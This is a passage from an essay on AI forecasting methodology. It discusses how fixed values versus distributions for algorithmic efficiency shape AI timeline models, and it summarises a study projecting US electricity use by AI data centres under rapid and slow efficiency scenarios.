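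A fixed ceiling is a prior with all its probability on one value, so no data can change it. In a related criticism quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated core variables, including algorithmic efficiency, as single values instead of distributions. The model gave human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's median forecasts predict.

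A distribution is better than a single number only if it is wide enough. Forethought's range starts at six orders of magnitude, so its simulations never include *GATE*'s central estimate of four or five, even though Forethought's later starting point should leave less room for improvement. Each model gives little or no weight to the other's main estimate. If a forecaster gave weight to both, the range would run from under two orders of magnitude to 16 or more, and the forecast for the 2030s would be correspondingly vague.

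### An example from electricity demand

Assumptions about when efficiency gains end can change forecasts of other quantities too. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to GCAM, a long-range model of energy, the economy and the climate, and ran scenarios for the United States up to 2050. Electricity use in their model is:

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

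S is the number of operations AI systems perform, and γ is the energy per operation, including cooling and other overheads. If γ stays constant, AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 and 830 by 2050, or roughly 10% of all US electricity.

Kim and colleagues then model two scenarios for falling energy per operation. In the rapid scenario, the number of operations per unit of energy doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 and then levels off. In the slow one, it rises by about 180% per decade and keeps rising. From 2023 to 2035, energy efficiency increases 35-fold in the rapid scenario but only 3.4-fold in the slow one, which doesn't reach the rapid scenario's plateau until the late 2050s.

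In the model, demand for AI grows with income, and that growth eventually outweighs the efficiency gains. On the rapid path, this happens only after the gains have levelled off, and only if demand responds very strongly to income. On the slow path, it happens earlier and under more moderate assumptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that assuming rapid gains that level off, rather than slower gains that last, can shift this point "by decades". They treat the rapid path as a stress test because it reduces electricity use to implausibly low levels.

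How strongly demand responds to income is at least as uncertain as efficiency. Assuming a stronger response to income raises projected mid-century electricity use by about 150%, whereas varying the response to prices changes it by no more than 5%.

The study models the energy efficiency of hardware and data centres, but not algorithmic efficiency. A better algorithm would reduce the number of operations needed for a task without changing the energy per operation. Because the model measures AI output in operations, it would record such an improvement as less output, even if users got the same service. To include a plateau in algorithmic efficiency, the model would need a separate measure of the tasks AI completes and an assumption about how many operations each task takes.
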